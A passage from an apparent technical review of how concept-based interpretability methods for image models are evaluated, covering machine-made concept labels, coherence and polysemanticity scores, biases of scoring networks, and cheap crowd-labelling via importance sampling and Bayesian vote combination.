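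Systematic mistakes are harmful because a projection can learn them. If a labeller reports a boat whenever it detects water, a projection trained on its labels will learn to detect water and call it "boat". Write δ(x) for the error in picture x, meaning the machine's label minus the true one, and fⱼ(x) for activation j. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a linear projection trained on machine-made labels is also the best one for the true labels if

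the average of δ(x) · fⱼ(x) is zero for every activation j

This holds if there are no errors, or if the errors are unrelated to anything the network has computed.

The condition is stricter than correct yes-or-no answers require. Random flips don't quite satisfy it, because a striped picture can only lose its label and any other picture can only gain one. The flips pull the concept scores towards one half but not past it, so the yes-or-no answers stay correct.

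To find systematic mistakes, Schmalwasser and colleagues correlated each concept's label errors with each activation. The errors of all three labellers clearly correlated with particular activations, on Elements and for the first 50 concepts of CUB. Errors introduced by flipping labels at random showed almost no such correlation.

The calculation uses δ, so it needs the true labels. On CUB, the labels treated as true come from humans, so mistakes in them count as the machine's errors.

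Without true labels, comparing two labellers provides a limited check. Whenever they give different yes-or-no answers, exactly one is wrong, so if they disagree on 30 per cent of the pictures, their error rates add to at least 30 per cent. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because both may make the same mistake if, for example, they learned from captions that boats go with water.

### Why Grounding DINO comes both first and last

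Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labellers by the error correlations. On Elements, the average correlation is 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Grounding DINO ranks first. But the literal classifier gets only 4 per cent right with Grounding DINO's concepts, barely more than the 3 per cent expected from guessing. It gets 54 per cent right with CLIP's concepts and 78 per cent with DINOv3's.

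The differences between the correlations are small, and the averages may not be comparable across labellers. Grounding DINO made no errors on "triangle" and "blue", so the correlation with its errors is undefined for those two concepts. If there are ten concepts and the average counts these two as zero, the other eight average about 0.18, which would put Grounding DINO last.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the errors or their average. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a projection unfaithful when the errors are both large and correlated with the activations, so ranking by correlation alone uses only half of their criterion. The average matters because Grounding DINO's mistakes appear to be largely one-sided. It often failed to detect concepts that were present, probably because it had learned from photographs and the Elements pictures are geometric shapes on a white background.

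One-sided errors could also explain why the literal classifier is almost always wrong even though concept accuracy is 85 per cent. Suppose the detector almost never detects stripes. The projection then learns to give "striped" a low score in every picture. This is correct for most pictures, because most have no stripes, but the literal classifier always chooses another texture. The classifier must get shape, colour and texture all right, so if it got each right a third of the time, it would be right for only 1 in 27 pictures, or about 4 per cent.

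Schmalwasser and colleagues don't test this explanation. One could test it directly by shifting the scores so that every concept has the same average, then applying the literal classifier again. If its accuracy rose sharply, the directions would be mostly sound and the one-sided labels would have spoiled only the thresholds.

### Machine-made labels for real pictures

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared machine-made labels with reference labels on three datasets. On CUB, Grounding DINO had a precision (the share of its labels that were right) of 0.97 and a recall (the share of true labels it found) of 0.90. These fell to 0.56 and 0.54 on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with concepts such as "bangs" and "wearing necktie". On Shapes3d they were 0.18 and 0.64, but its computer-drawn geometric shapes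 are an unfair test for models trained on photographs.

The good result on CUB may be partly due to the class labels. In the standard procedure of Srivastava and colleagues, the detector looks only for concepts on a list made for the picture's own class. If Debole and colleagues kept this step, the detector could rarely assign a concept that the species lacks. They also tested LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model, with a prompt that began by stating the picture's class. On CUB, the model could therefore infer the attributes from the species rather than from the picture.

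*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect on the finished models and adds Derma, a set of skin lesion pictures. The table compares a CBM trained on human labels with models trained on labels from CLIP and Grounding DINO. Each cell gives the F1 score for the task, followed by the AUC for the concepts. The AUC is the probability that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

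| Dataset | Reference labels | CLIP | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.72 | 0.49, 0.68 |
| CelebA | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.99, 0.68 | 0.98, 0.62 |
| Derma | 0.68, 0.91 | 0.51, 0.56 | 0.43, 0.50 |
| CUB | 0.69, 0.97 | 0.67, 0.45 | 0.60, 0.91 |

On CUB, the model with CLIP labels classifies species almost as accurately as the one with human labels, but its concept scores are slightly worse than random guessing. On CelebA, both machine-labelled models beat the human-labelled one at the task but detect the concepts much less reliably. These models, which people actually use, show the same combination of good task performance and poor concept detection as models with random directions.

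The 2025 paper gives much lower concept scores for some of the same models, such as 0.31 instead of 0.72 for CLIP labels on Shapes3d. The two papers probably calculate the score differently, since an AUC of 0.31 would mean the concepts were worse than random guessing. Both papers find that task performance is a poor guide to concept quality.

In these comparisons, every model had to use the dataset's list of concepts. Normally, a language model writes the list, and one can reject some of the names without looking at any pictures. Debole and colleagues found "a Mohs hardness of 10", "loud, rasping voice" and "a trackpad or mouse" among the concepts that earlier researchers had used to classify the birds in CUB. No unit can detect a voice in a photograph, so a unit named "loud, rasping voice" must have the wrong name.

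### Newer models as annotators and judges

CLIP dates from 2021, and current vision-language models are much better at describing pictures. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), recent multimodal models described two sets of pictures about as well as the top-ranked people. Older models were about as good as the bottom-ranked people on one set and significantly worse on the other. The failures of CLIP and Grounding DINO therefore don't show how well a current model would label beaks. Gemini and GPT models scored the descriptions, though, and may miss the same things as the models they rated.

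People also disagree about concepts. For *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark of the visual reasons that models give for their answers, three reviewers judged concept masks that a panel of automatic verifiers had checked. The reviewers agreed on 87 per cent of the masks for textures, materials and shapes, but on 69 per cent for the most basic concepts. When people and the panel disagreed, the panel had rejected a valid mask in 56 per cent of cases and kept a bad one in the rest. The panel's errors go in both directions, so they are less likely to shift a threshold than Grounding DINO's one-sided errors, but they may still be systematic if they cluster on certain concepts.

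A high rate of agreement with people can hide a one-sided error. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether a vision-language model's wrong answers were genuine errors or due to bad annotations. Three people judged 127 of the same questions, and their majority vote agreed with GPT-5.4 on 88 per cent and with Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 per cent. But the people classed 84 per cent of the questions as genuine errors, so a judge that always gave this answer would also have agreed with them on 84 per cent.

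The people classed 16 per cent of the questions as badly annotated or ambiguous, while the models classed 3 and 11 per cent that way. Part of this gap may come from sampling, because the people's questions included extra ones that a model had flagged. If the gap is real, a researcher who used these models to clean concept labels would miss many bad ones.

*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of features in image generators, contains a clearer example. In each of five experiments, a vision-language model repeated the work of three human annotators. In four of them, the model agreed with an annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. The fifth tested whether changing certain features would remove an object's identity but keep its shape, for instance by turning a baseball bat into a plain stick. The annotators no longer recognised 114 stick-like objects as bats, but the model labelled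 53 of them clear bats. The change had worked in 87.5 per cent of the pictures according to the annotators, but in only 37.5 per cent according to the model.

No one could have predicted this failure from the other four experiments. It resembles the confusion of boats with water, since a model that has seen many bats may infer one from its outline or surroundings. Likewise, a labeller that does well on "red wing" and "long legs" may fail on "curved beak", and people have to label at least some pictures of curved beaks to find out.

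Language models are more reliable when the task involves only words. For *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), one author judged whether the two phrases in each of 307 pairs named the same concept, without seeing the automatic scores. Two language models agreed with these judgements almost perfectly, with kappas (agreement beyond chance) of 0.95 and 0.93 on the pairs they scored. A language model can therefore tell whether two people have given a unit the same name, but the name may still be wrong if both people looked at the same misleading examples.

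### Automated scores and untrained networks

For units in language models, researchers often have one language model write the name and then use a language model to test it. Heap and colleagues used a version of this test called fuzzing. The language model acting as judge receives a feature's description and passages with some words marked. Using only the description, it has to distinguish passages where the feature is active on the marked words from passages where it isn't. Its performance is scored by AUC.

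This does test the name, because the correct answers come from the feature's activations. In a control condition, the researchers replaced each word's representation with fresh random numbers every time the word appeared, so no feature could respond consistently to anything in the text. Scores fell to about chance.

The comparison with random weights shows, however, that the score fails as a test of what the network has learned. At the largest size, 6.9 billion parameters, the trained network had little or no advantage over the random one. Its advantage was clearer at the smallest sizes, which fits an earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random networks when the networks have only one layer.

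*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar result when the network is trained but parts of the SAE are random. One baseline fixed the SAE's directions at random values, another fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active, and a third let the directions move only slightly from their random starting values. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

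The third baseline is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length could come from training. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so training could add a great deal. In the first baseline, the SAE could still learn when to activate each fixed direction.

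Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In the random networks, features tended to respond to only one or a few words, so a description such as "the word 'river'" could be correct and score highly. In the trained network, features responded to a wider range of words in the later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties.

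## Does resemblance among a concept's image regions show that the concept is sound?

Researchers can test a concept's coherence without labels for beaks or wings, because the claim doesn't involve the concept's name. They do need a way to measure how much the regions that activate the concept resemble one another. Comparing pixels doesn't work, because two photographs of the same red wing can differ in almost every pixel. Researchers therefore run the pictures through a second network, the scoring network, and compare the embeddings (lists of numbers) it produces for the highlighted regions.

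### From heat maps to a score

The C²-score, which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduced with FaCT, uses DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabeled photographs. DINOv2 produces a feature vector for each patch of a picture I, and another network upsamples this grid of vectors to give every pixel p its own vector F(I, p). The researchers subtract the dataset's average vector because otherwise unrelated pixels had similar vectors. For example, a point on a broom was noticeably similar to points all over pictures that contained no broom.

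The concept's heat map, rescaled so that its values A(I, p) add up to 1, determines how much each pixel counts:

e(I) = Σₚ A(I, p) · F(I, p)

If all the heat lies on a wing, e(I) describes the wing, but if half of it lies on the sky, half of the description is of the sky.

Let S(I) be the concept's activation on picture I, divided by its total activation over all pictures. The concept's consistency is

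Σ S(I) · S(J) · cos(e(I), e(J))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different pictures. Pairs of strongly activating pictures count most. The C²-score is the average consistency of all the concepts minus the consistency of a random concept, which has a random heat map on every picture.

In an invented example, a concept called "red wing" is active in three pictures. To keep the arithmetic simple, each feature vector has only two numbers, (1, 0) for wings and (0, 1) for leaves.

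| Picture | Activation | S | Heat | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.5 | 80% wing, 20% leaves | (0.8, 0.2) |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 60% wing, 40% leaves | (0.6, 0.4) |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 100% leaves | (0, 1) |

The cosines are 0.94 for A and B, 0.24 for A and C, and 0.55 for B and C. Each pair counts twice, so the consistency is

2 × (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.55) ≈ 0.40

Whether a consistency score of 0.40 is good depends on which images are compared. On ImageNet, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured a random consistency of 0.0005 across all classes but an average of 0.40 within a single class, because images of the same class have similar features whichever regions the heatmap highlights. Relative to these baselines, a score of 0.40 would remain 0.40 for a concept that draws on all classes but fall to zero for one tested within a typical class.

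Subtracting the random value corrects for chance, but shared and class-specific concepts still have different maximum scores. A shared concept can score nearly 1, while a class-specific one can't exceed about 0.60 in a typical class. This favours FaCT, whose concepts are shared, over class-by-class methods such as CRAFT. Dividing the result by one minus the random value would give both kinds the same maximum. The comparison with the network's single channels doesn't have this problem, since channels are shared too. In that comparison, FaCT's concepts averaged 0.37 and the channels 0.09.

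### Comparison with part annotations and user ratings

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call the C²-score superior to human part annotations. Their evidence is a few example pictures from PartImageNet, with DINOv2's features shown in colour beside the human masks. The features separate details that the masks leave out, such as a floral dress. The examples support the claim that the score can handle concepts outside the annotators' vocabulary, but they don't show how the two methods compare on parts that the annotators did mark, such as heads and wheels. One could test this by calculating both scores for the concepts that match a mask and asking people about the cases where the scores disagree.

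In the FaCT user study, 38 participants each rated about 20 late-layer concepts. The rank correlation between a participant's ratings and the concepts' consistency scores was positive for all 38, above 0.4 for 33 of them and above 0.7 for 20. With 20 concepts, a single correlation of 0.4 could be due to chance, but positive correlations for all 38 participants could not, even though participants in the same group saw the same concepts. The researchers acknowledge that a study devoted to the consistency score could reveal more.

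### Wrong in the same way every time

Alshami and colleagues use a similar score, semantic coherence, in CBM-Bench. This score also pools DINOv2 features under the heat map, but it gives every pair of pictures equal weight and doesn't subtract a random value. For supervised models, the pictures are those labelled as containing the concept.

The six supervised CBMs have coherence scores of 46 to 52 per cent on CUB, 42 to 45 per cent on PartImageNet and 34 to 40 per cent on Pascal-Part. Without a baseline for randomly chosen regions, it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the concepts. Every CUB picture shows a bird, so random regions would also be somewhat alike. The score is also only slightly lower when concept predictions are bad. The minimal CBM has by far the lowest concept accuracy on CUB, but its coherence is only three to six points below that of the other models.

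A concept's image regions can resemble one another and still be the wrong regions. Alshami and colleagues suggest that these models' poorly localised heat maps can be "consistently wrong". If a unit called "curved beak" highlights the whole bird every time, its regions will resemble one another about as much as birds do. If it instead responds only to long legs, it could score higher for resemblance, because legs look more alike than whole birds.

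Another of their tests, which uses synthetic birds with one attribute replaced by another, shows that these concepts often fail to track the attribute they are named after. The models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34 per cent of cases, which is below chance, and correctly reported the old one as absent in 50 to 61 per cent. Coherence can't reveal this failure because it measures only how closely the regions resemble one another, not whether they match the concept's name.

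### One theme or several

An average similarity can also hide a mixture of different kinds of regions. Suppose that eight of a unit's top 15 regions show red wings and seven show berries, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. The average over all pairs is 0.47. A unit whose 15 regions all have a similarity of 0.47 to one another gets the same coherence score without any such split.

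Alshami and colleagues therefore introduced the visual polysemanticity score (VPS). For each concept, they take the 15 most strongly activating pictures, compute the DINOv2 embedding of each highlighted region, and sort the embeddings into two to six clusters. They measure how distinct the clusters are with the silhouette score. If a region's average distance is a to the others in its own cluster and b to those in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

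(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the concept's score is the average over its regions, for the number of clusters that gives the highest value. With distances of 0.1 and 0.9, as in the example with wings and berries, the silhouette is 0.89. With distances of 0.30 and 0.33, it is 0.09. A concept counts as visually polysemantic if its score reaches a threshold τ, and the VPS of a model is the share of its concepts that do.

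The table shows both scores for five unsupervised CBMs on 5,000 pictures of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, with τ = 0.10. DN-CBM, MSAE and CFM use SAEs. MSAE and CFM use Matryoshka SAEs, in which smaller dictionaries are nested inside larger ones and each has to rebuild the activations by itself. D-CBM clusters cut-out pieces of pictures, and SALF-CBM uses CLIP to learn a map for each concept.

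| Model | Visually polysemantic concepts | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|
| CFM | 33% | 0.27 |
| D-CBM | 38% | 0.19 |
| MSAE | 39% | 0.35 |
| DN-CBM | 62% | 0.19 |
| SALF-CBM | 65% | 0.16 |

The two Matryoshka models have the highest coherence and also do well on VPS. On CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, they have the lowest VPS of the five models. Part of the difference in coherence may come from the heat maps, since CFM and SALF-CBM have built-in maps and the other three needed a separate attribution method.

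D-CBM has almost the same VPS as MSAE but much lower coherence. Alshami and colleagues credit its low VPS to the clustering it uses to find concepts. The score may also be low because VPS can't distinguish a concept with one theme from a concept with none. If 15 regions have nothing in common and are all equally far apart, then a equals b, the silhouette is 0, and the concept counts as having a single meaning. A low VPS is therefore a good sign only when coherence is high.

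### Two scores in conflict

CBM-Bench also includes a score based on language, concept polysemantic entropy (CPE), which other researchers had proposed. It starts from the same top 15 pictures and cuts out the highlighted regions. A vision-language model describes each region in short phrases, and the procedure merges phrases that mean the same thing. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of the n remaining phrases, then

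CPE = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ / log n

A value near 0 means that one phrase dominates, and 1 means that all the phrases are equally common.

CPE rates all five models as highly polysemantic and ranks CFM and MSAE among the worst, while VPS ranks them among the best. Alshami and colleagues attribute this disagreement to CPE. They argue that describing regions in language may group together ones that look different or miss fine visual detail, and that cutting out regions at a fixed threshold can distort the vision-language model's input.

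The formula itself may add to the problem. Suppose that 15 pictures of red wings yield "red wing" five times, "wing" four times, "red feathers" three times and "bird" three times. If the procedure fails to merge these phrases, CPE is 0.98, nearly the maximum, although all the regions show the same thing. Dividing by log n also removes most of the difference between a few meanings and many. Two phrases split eight to seven give 0.997, and fifteen different phrases give 1. (The published version adds extra entries when a concept has very few phrases, which changes the exact values.)

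The formulas alone could not show which score was right. Alshami and colleagues relied on example patches, which looked alike within each concept, and on user studies by the models' developers, which had found that the concepts largely had single meanings. They then had 45 people judge 60 concepts, using five highlighted regions per concept. The participants agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their judgements had a rank correlation of 0.513 with VPS (p = 0.023) and 0.175 with CPE (p = 0.002).

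These figures are odd because the stronger correlation has the higher p-value. With 60 concepts, a correlation of 0.175 would have a p-value of about 0.18, and a correlation of 0.513 would have one far below 0.001. The published p-values would fit about 20 comparisons for VPS and 300 for CPE, so the two correlations seem to come from different amounts of data. Alshami and colleagues note that the p-values don't establish a difference between the correlations.

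It was reasonable to let people decide between the scores, because whether a group of regions shows one thing or several depends partly on how people divide up what they see. A score that doesn't match their judgments isn't measuring what it should. But the evidence for VPS has weaknesses. The example patches are a small sample, and two of the benchmark's authors also helped to develop CFM. More importantly, the researchers preferred VPS partly because it matched the belief that SAE concepts largely show one thing each, so its low values for SAE models aren't independent evidence for that belief. A fairer test would choose between the scores using some models and check the chosen score on others, with raters who don't know which model each concept came from.

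The conclusion that most of the concepts have a single meaning also depends on the threshold. All five models look monosemantic at strict thresholds, but at τ = 0.10 on COCO, a third of the concepts are polysemantic even in the best model.

### The scoring network decides what counts as similar

The main objection to all these scores except CPE is that they measure similarity according to one particular network. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) investigated which parts of two pictures make a network treat them as similar. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP relied on a text logo in the lower left corner. In pictures that contained both people and fish, every unsupervised network tested responded to the people and not to the fish. A scoring network with such a bias could give a high coherence score to a unit because its pictures share a logo, or to a "fish" unit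 that mixes very different fish.

Weighting the features by the heat map reduces the influence of a logo outside the highlighted region but doesn't eliminate it, because each DINOv2 feature vector also carries information from the rest of the picture.

The bias is hardest to detect when the scoring network shares it with the network under test. Pardyl and colleagues learn DisParQ's concepts from DINOv2's features, so scoring them with DINOv2 would largely compare the network with itself. Their test with human participants is therefore more informative. CFM's features also combine CLIP with a relative of DINOv2, which may contribute to its good results in CBM-Bench.

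One reply is to repeat the measurement with other networks. Alshami and colleagues recalculated VPS with a version of CLIP and with the original DINO. At thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10, CFM and MSAE still had the two lowest values on all three annotated datasets. At higher thresholds, the differences narrowed and some models changed rank, especially on CUB. A quirk of DINOv2 alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but the replacement networks belong to the same two families as the networks that supply the features for four of the five models. Comparing networks would have exposed CLIP's reliance on the logo in the garbage truck example, because two of the others relied on the truck itself, but no comparison among the networks tested would have exposed the neglect of fish.

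Networks also differ in how similar their embeddings of different pictures are. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found an average cosine of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model trained on pictures and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3. They then scored SAEs with each network, using the MonoSemanticity score, an activation-weighted average of the similarity between whole pictures. CLIP consistently gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest.

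Subtracting a random baseline removes much of this inflation. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) introduced the MonoSemanticity score and used it to compare CLIP's neurons with SAE features. In one setting, the average score rose from 0.01 for neurons to 0.19 for SAE features with DINOv2 as the scoring network, and from 0.48 to 0.61 with CLIP. The neuron averages are close to what arbitrary pairs of images would score. The gains over them, 0.18 and 0.13, differ much less than the raw scores.

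Each method needs its own baseline. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) compared two methods for translating a language model's internal directions into words, scoring each list of words by the similarity of their embeddings. The newer method scored higher even for random matrices, so without that control the comparison would have greatly exaggerated the improvement. No baseline can correct for a network that represents the wrong things as similar, because subtracting a constant from every concept's score does not change how the concepts rank.

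### Scores without a scoring network

Filus and Pokuciński propose the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), which does not use the outside network. Each picture is represented by the set of SAE features active in it. The similarity of two pictures is the number of features they share divided by the number active in either. If one picture activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another activates 2, 3, 4 and 5, they share three of five, so the similarity is 0.6. A feature's score is the average similarity over pairs of pictures that activate it.

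They reason that a feature for birds' wings will usually be active alongside features for beaks and feathers, while a mixed feature will be active alongside a more varied set. This assumption penalises concepts that occur in many settings. A feature that responds only to the colour red, on birds, cars and flags alike, has a single meaning but would get a low score. TMS also measures similarity using the model under test instead of an outside network, so if that model represents fish poorly, the score will also account for them poorly.

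Their results offer some evidence that coherence and influence go together. They trained 18 SAEs on each of three networks, fitted a linear classifier to each SAE's features, and deleted the feature with the largest weight for a class. The correlation between the drop in accuracy and the SAE's average TMS was between 0.72 and 0.84. But SAEs that allow fewer active features often had both higher scores and larger drops, so sparsity may explain much of the correlation. The correlation is also between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show that the more coherent features within one SAE matter more.

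Dictionary disentanglement, another score in CBM-Bench, uses no pictures at all. For each of the K directions d in an SAE's dictionary, scaled to length one, it is

1 − (1 / (K − 1)) Σ max(0, dᵢ · dⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other directions. All three SAE models score high, and Alshami and colleagues conclude that their dictionaries contain few duplicates. The average is too forgiving to establish that. In a dictionary of 6,144 directions, an exact copy of a direction lowers its score by only 1/6,143, or 0.00016. Random directions in a space of 768 dimensions would score about 0.986. The largest cosine between a direction and any other would reveal duplicates much better. Even then, distinct directions may not have distinct or understandable meanings, and Alshami and colleagues present the score only as a check for geometric redundancy.

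### Checking the scoring network against people

The shared-bias objection is strongest when nobody has compared the score with human judgement. Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 pictures that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. The majority of three answers matched the MonoSemanticity score for 79 per cent of 1,000 pairs of units. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, barely better than guessing, and above 90 per cent when they differed most. Scores based on CLIP matched people's answers about as often as those based on DINOv2. A large difference in score between two concepts therefore usually matches what people see, but a small one is uninformative.

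*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that its computed measures of clarity, similarity and polysemanticity often outperformed the participants in its user studies. Such measures can be more consistent than people, but they can't outperform people at judging whether a set of regions looks like one thing to people, because that question has no right answer independent of human judgment.

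A scoring network can be good at matching textures and still be a poor guide to whether a late-layer concept makes sense to people. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used a measure of perceptual similarity to imitate people's answers in a forced-choice test. The measure matched their answers for the early layers of a ResNet-50, which respond to simple patterns, but was less accurate for later layers. Colin and colleagues compared six vision models with human judgements of similarity. The models with more interpretable features tended to agree with people about broad categories, such as which objects are of the same general kind. Interpretability was not linked in the same way to agreement about fine visual detail.

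DINOv2's low click score in the same research doesn't disqualify it as a scoring network, because its overall similarities may match human judgement even if people find its individual features hard to locate. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call DINOv2's limits for different kinds of concept an open question.

Answering that question for a particular set of pictures can be cheap. Pach and colleagues paid two cents per answer, so their 3,000 answers cost about $60. Comparing medical pictures would cost more, because the people doing it would need to know how to tell one kind of lesion from another.

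## If some labels are needed, what is the cheapest way to get them?

Testing a concept's name requires labels from outside the network, but not for every picture. Researchers can have people label a small, well-chosen sample of real photographs, or they can generate pictures and so know in advance which concepts they show.

### What it costs to rate everything

In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues scored neuron names by correlation, one of the few scores that pass the sanity checks. They wanted to compute it over all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Each Mechanical Turk task showed a worker 15 pictures and a name such as "ground beetle", and the worker ticked the pictures that fitted. A task cost 6 cents including fees, or 0.4 cents per picture. Three ratings of every picture would cost 50,000 × 3 × $0.004 = $600 for one neuron and one name. For a few thousand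 neurons, the total could reach about a million dollars.

Their finished study tested 1,000 pairs of unit and name for $2,160. Each pair cost $2.16, for 180 pictures with three ratings each. They estimate that reaching the same accuracy with random pictures and majority votes would have cost about $90,000. Better picture selection reduced the number of pictures about 13-fold, and a better method of combining ratings reduced the number of ratings per picture about threefold.

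Random sampling is wasteful because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 0.5 per cent of pictures, a random sample of 100 misses it with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. In that case, the rater answers "no" a hundred times and the correlation can't be calculated.

### Choosing pictures without biasing the answer

A computer can calculate a unit's activation on every picture at almost no cost, so only the labels are missing. The correlation is an average over all N pictures of

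hᵢ = (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σ_a σ_c)

where aᵢ is the unit's activation on picture i and cᵢ is the label. Suppose an experimenter draws n pictures, and picture i has probability qᵢ of being the one drawn each time, instead of 1/N. To correct for the uneven sampling, the experimenter divides each value by N·qᵢ:

estimate = (1/n) Σ hᵢ / (N qᵢ)

The expected value of each term is

Σ qᵢ · hᵢ / (N qᵢ) = (1/N) Σ hᵢ

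which is the average over the whole collection. The probabilities cancel, so a cheap model can choose them without shifting the expected answer, provided that every picture that matters has some chance of selection. This technique is called importance sampling.

A simpler average shows how it works. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 photographs show a curved beak, and an experimenter wants to estimate this share. A cheap model flags 200 photographs, of which 40 really show a curved beak, and misses the other 10. The experimenter draws 100 flagged and 100 unflagged photographs. Flagged photographs make up 2 per cent of the collection but half of the sample, so each gets a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. Each unflagged one gets 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. On average, the sample contains 20 curved beaks from the flagged group and about 0.1 from the rest, so the expected estimate is

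(20 × 0.04 + 0.102 × 1.96) / 200 = 0.005

which is correct. If the cheap model had flagged 200 photographs at random, the expected estimate would still be 0.005.

However, a single sample can be inaccurate. About nine times in ten, the sample contains none of the beaks that the model missed, and the estimate is around 0.4 per cent. Most other samples contain one, which raises the estimate to about 1.4 per cent. This is still far better than drawing 200 photographs at random, which would include no curved beaks 37 per cent of the time.

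Without the weights, the experimenter would wrongly conclude that 10 per cent of the photographs show a curved beak. Correlation failed the extra-labels test for the same reason when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it on an unweighted mix of top-activating and random inputs.

The estimate varies least when qᵢ is proportional to the size of hᵢ, because no single picture then has an outsized effect. Setting qᵢ this way would require knowing the labels beforehand, so Oikarinen and colleagues substitute guesses from SigLIP, a model trained, like CLIP, on pictures and captions. Because SigLIP is sometimes wrong, they base only 80 per cent of the sampling probability on its guesses and spread the other 20 per cent evenly over all the pictures. A picture that SigLIP scores as irrelevant still has a fifth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, so no weight can exceed 5.

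The cancellation is exact for a simple average but only approximate for a correlation, because the formula for hᵢ uses the concept's average and standard deviation, which have to be estimated from the same sample of labels. The resulting bias shrinks as the sample grows.

To see how much the results depend on SigLIP, *Beyond Top Activations* groups 2,048 neurons by how well SigLIP detects their concepts. The table shows the average relative error in the correlation with 180 labelled pictures. It gives SigLIP's performance as an AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing.

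| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Random pictures | SigLIP-guided pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Using a model to choose which images to label reduces the error here more than sevenfold if the model is good, and does no harm if it is poor. This is partly because the method also favours images with high activations, which are informative even when SigLIP's prediction is wrong. Sampling by activation alone also beat random sampling by a wide margin. Replacing SigLIP with the older CLIP raised the error by only about 5 per cent in relative terms.

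### Combining ratings that are often wrong

The crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 23 per cent of the time. At that error rate, most "yes" ratings for a rare concept would be false. If 50 of 10,000 pictures show the concept and each gets one rating, we would expect 0.23 × 9,950 ≈ 2,290 false "yes" ratings and 0.77 × 50 ≈ 39 true ones. A unit that detected the concept perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.09 with these ratings.

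A majority vote of three raters helps, but it ignores how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule instead, which starts from a prior (the probability that the concept is present before anybody has looked) and updates it with each vote. If β is the prior, η the error rate and k the number of "yes" votes out of m, the probability that the concept is present is

β(1−η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [β(1−η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1−β)ηᵏ(1−η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

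With an error rate of 23 per cent, three votes give these probabilities:

| "Yes" votes | Prior of 5% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 1 of 3 | 1.5% | 23% |
| 2 of 3 | 15% | 77% |
| 3 of 3 | 66% | 97% |

A majority vote would record the concept as present in a picture with two "yes" votes. But with a 5 per cent prior, the concept is probably absent, and the picture's label in the correlation is 0.15. The exact prior matters less than it seems from the table. Correlation doesn't change when all the labels shrink by the same factor, and in a test on Mechanical Turk ratings, any flat prior between 2 and 20 per cent worked well.

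The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If all three fail to see redness on dark skin, as may have happened with SkinCon, their agreement still counts as strong evidence that the redness is absent. The formula also uses the same error rate for false alarms and misses. Workers who tick pictures in a grid of 15 may miss a concept more often than they wrongly report one, in which case there would be fewer false alarms than in the example above. Oikarinen and colleagues tried letting the error rate vary between pictures, but this worked slightly worse, perhaps because nine ratings per picture were too few to estimate it.

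The money could be better spent on better raters. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.19 and 0.27 for the crowd workers in the main study. Three of the researchers rated pictures for the ten neurons in the validation test and reached 0.77, against 0.40 for the crowd on the same neurons. Some of the disagreement in the main study came from names that nobody could apply, such as "Undetermined Selectivity". The workers' speed probably contributed too, since they were paid 5 cents per task and spent about 15 seconds on it, or one second per picture. By the same formula, one "yes" from a rater who errs 5 per cent of the time raises the probability that a picture shows the concept from 5 to 50 per cent. Three crowd workers raise it further when they all say "yes", but they all say "yes" for only 46 per cent of the pictures that show the concept.

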